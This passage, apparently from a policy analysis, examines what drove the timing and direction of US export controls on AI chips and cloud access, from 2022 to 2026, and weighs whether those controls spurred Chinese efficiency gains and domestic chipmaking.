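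News coverage adds to the confusion by connecting a rule to the latest event. In August, Stanciuc connected BIS's review of remote access to K3. In November, McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, connected the resulting rule to the scandal at Nvidia. Both connections are reasonable, but someone who read only one of the articles would come away with a different idea of the cause depending on which one it was.

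### Rules without a surprise

Some controls did not follow a surprising Chinese advance. *Where the Chips Fall* credits the 2022 rule with anticipating AI's importance before ChatGPT made it obvious.

The Diffusion Rule is another example. The Biden administration wrote in a White House fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the United States must not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". These aims concern American industry and would have applied whatever Chinese developers had released that winter.

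An American advance can also lead to an export control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a directive in June 2026 requiring Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The reported reason was the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

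This control applied to models, so it isn't directly comparable with the chip rules. It does show that the department can respond quickly to a model's abilities when it has power over the developer. The department has no such power over DeepSeek or Moonshot, and can only restrict what they buy or rent.

### Three years from notice to rule

The longest gap in the table is the 1,126 days between BIS's notice about overseas data centers and its remote access rule. The true delay was longer, because the count starts when BIS acknowledged the practice. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions earlier work that found iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, had rented access to A100s through third parties.

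Outside analysts also saw the gap. When the October 2023 rule came out, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) listed access to cloud computing among the difficult issues still unresolved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* later called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls.

In the meantime BIS took only partial steps, the warning sign for cloud providers and the guidance on training military models, both in 2025.

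Legal doubt explains part of the delay. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers, which helped persuade the House to pass a bill on remote access on January 12, 2026. But BIS used its existing powers to act that November, without waiting for the bill. It could probably have tried something similar in 2023 if officials had been willing to accept the legal risk and the cost to cloud companies.

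In its press release for the 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that rapid advances in cloud computing and AI infrastructure had made it easier to use American chips remotely. Renting had grown, but BIS had been giving advice about computing over a network since 2009, so lack of information is the least convincing explanation for the delay. The change between 2023 and 2026 was in how much officials wanted to stop the practice.

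### Trade talks, politics and the calendar

**Trade negotiations** explain the reversals of 2025 better than anything Chinese developers did. Trump and Xi agreed to their truce on October 30. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), whose docket number appears to contain the date November 6, a week after the truce. BIS could act this fast partly because pausing a rule is much easier than writing one, but no published rule has changed nearly as quickly in response to evidence about a Chinese model. Trade negotiations do not explain well why BIS tightened the controls in November 2026, just before Trump expected to meet Xi.

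**A change of administration** explains the end of the Diffusion Rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes Kessler, the new head of BIS, calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But the Trump administration kept many Biden-era controls, including those on memory and on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A change of administration also doesn't explain why the same administration restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within 96 days.

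**Industry lobbying** is harder to measure. Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, observed that BIS's reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule matched the industry's complaints. Nvidia had been the most prominent critic. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from allied governments too, so BIS was hearing similar objections from both governments and companies. Officials may also simply have agreed with the companies. Nvidia failed to prevent the H20 restriction in April 2025 or the remote access rule the next year. Lobbying therefore seems to explain delays and looser rules better than it explains tighter ones.

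**Congress** usually presses for tighter controls, with mixed results. The House passed its remote access bill on January 12. The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have assigned a docket number to its rule easing H200 sales the same day, since the number contains that date. An administration that wants to sell chips can evidently disregard a vote in one chamber. Congress may have had more influence in November, when, as Morrison Foerster noted, people were predicting intense oversight of the administration's handling of chip diversion.

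The timing of the Biden-era rules fits a schedule of **planned updates** well. CNAS noted that the October 2023 rules came out near the anniversary of the first ones. The gap was 375 days, and the next large package followed 412 days later. Raimondo had promised updates at least once a year. If officials were going to revise the rules every autumn anyway, a Chinese advance could affect the content of a revision without causing it. There is no visible annual pattern after January 2025.

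These explanations mostly concern when the government acted and whether it tightened or loosened the rules, and much less the rules' details. For example, the Sophgo case can explain why BIS began counting transistors in packages whose designers it didn't trust, which a trade truce can't explain.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese progress?

The rules may also have caused some of the advances that alarmed US officials. On this view, the controls pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to build their own.

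Some evidence supports the effect on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls, with more work on compressing models, running them efficiently, and fine-tuning only a small part of them. The gap they measured between Chinese and American copying of open projects was widest around events that directly restricted access to advanced computing. A more concrete example is DeepSeek's method for hiding the delays caused by the H800's slow links, a problem the rules had created.

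But developers everywhere were becoming more efficient. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. American companies had plenty of reasons to cut costs without export controls. At most, the controls account for whatever efficiency Chinese developers gained beyond that general trend, which nobody has measured well.

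China's support for domestic technology also predates the main controls. According to Jin and colleagues, its 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, made technological self-reliance a national priority. When the US later allowed H200 sales, China limited the imports. Under looser US rules, Chinese chipmakers would still have had government help and some protected customers, though probably fewer customers overall.

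The best reply to the claim comes from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who named the chip embargo as the company's main problem. Developers may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as excusing a weaker model or persuading Beijing to allow more imports, but their spending supports what they say. Chinese companies stockpiled memory, placed huge orders for H20s, and rented Blackwell chips abroad. They would have had less reason to do any of this if they had found a good substitute for computing power.

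A chip shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave their company worse off. Suppose that, compared with having no export controls, a developer gets a third as many chips and its engineers respond by making training 50% more efficient. The developer ends up with half as much effective computing power.

The case that the controls backfire is stronger for domestic chips than for training methods, especially over the long term. A better training method spreads in weeks, but customers who switch to Huawei help pay for factories and software that could last for decades. So far, the new supply of Chinese chips has been small. *Where the Chips Fall* notes that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, a type of memory several years old, when BIS restricted it. If they learn to make it and its successors in large numbers, the controls will be partly responsible, and China will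 no longer depend on one of the imports that made the controls effective.
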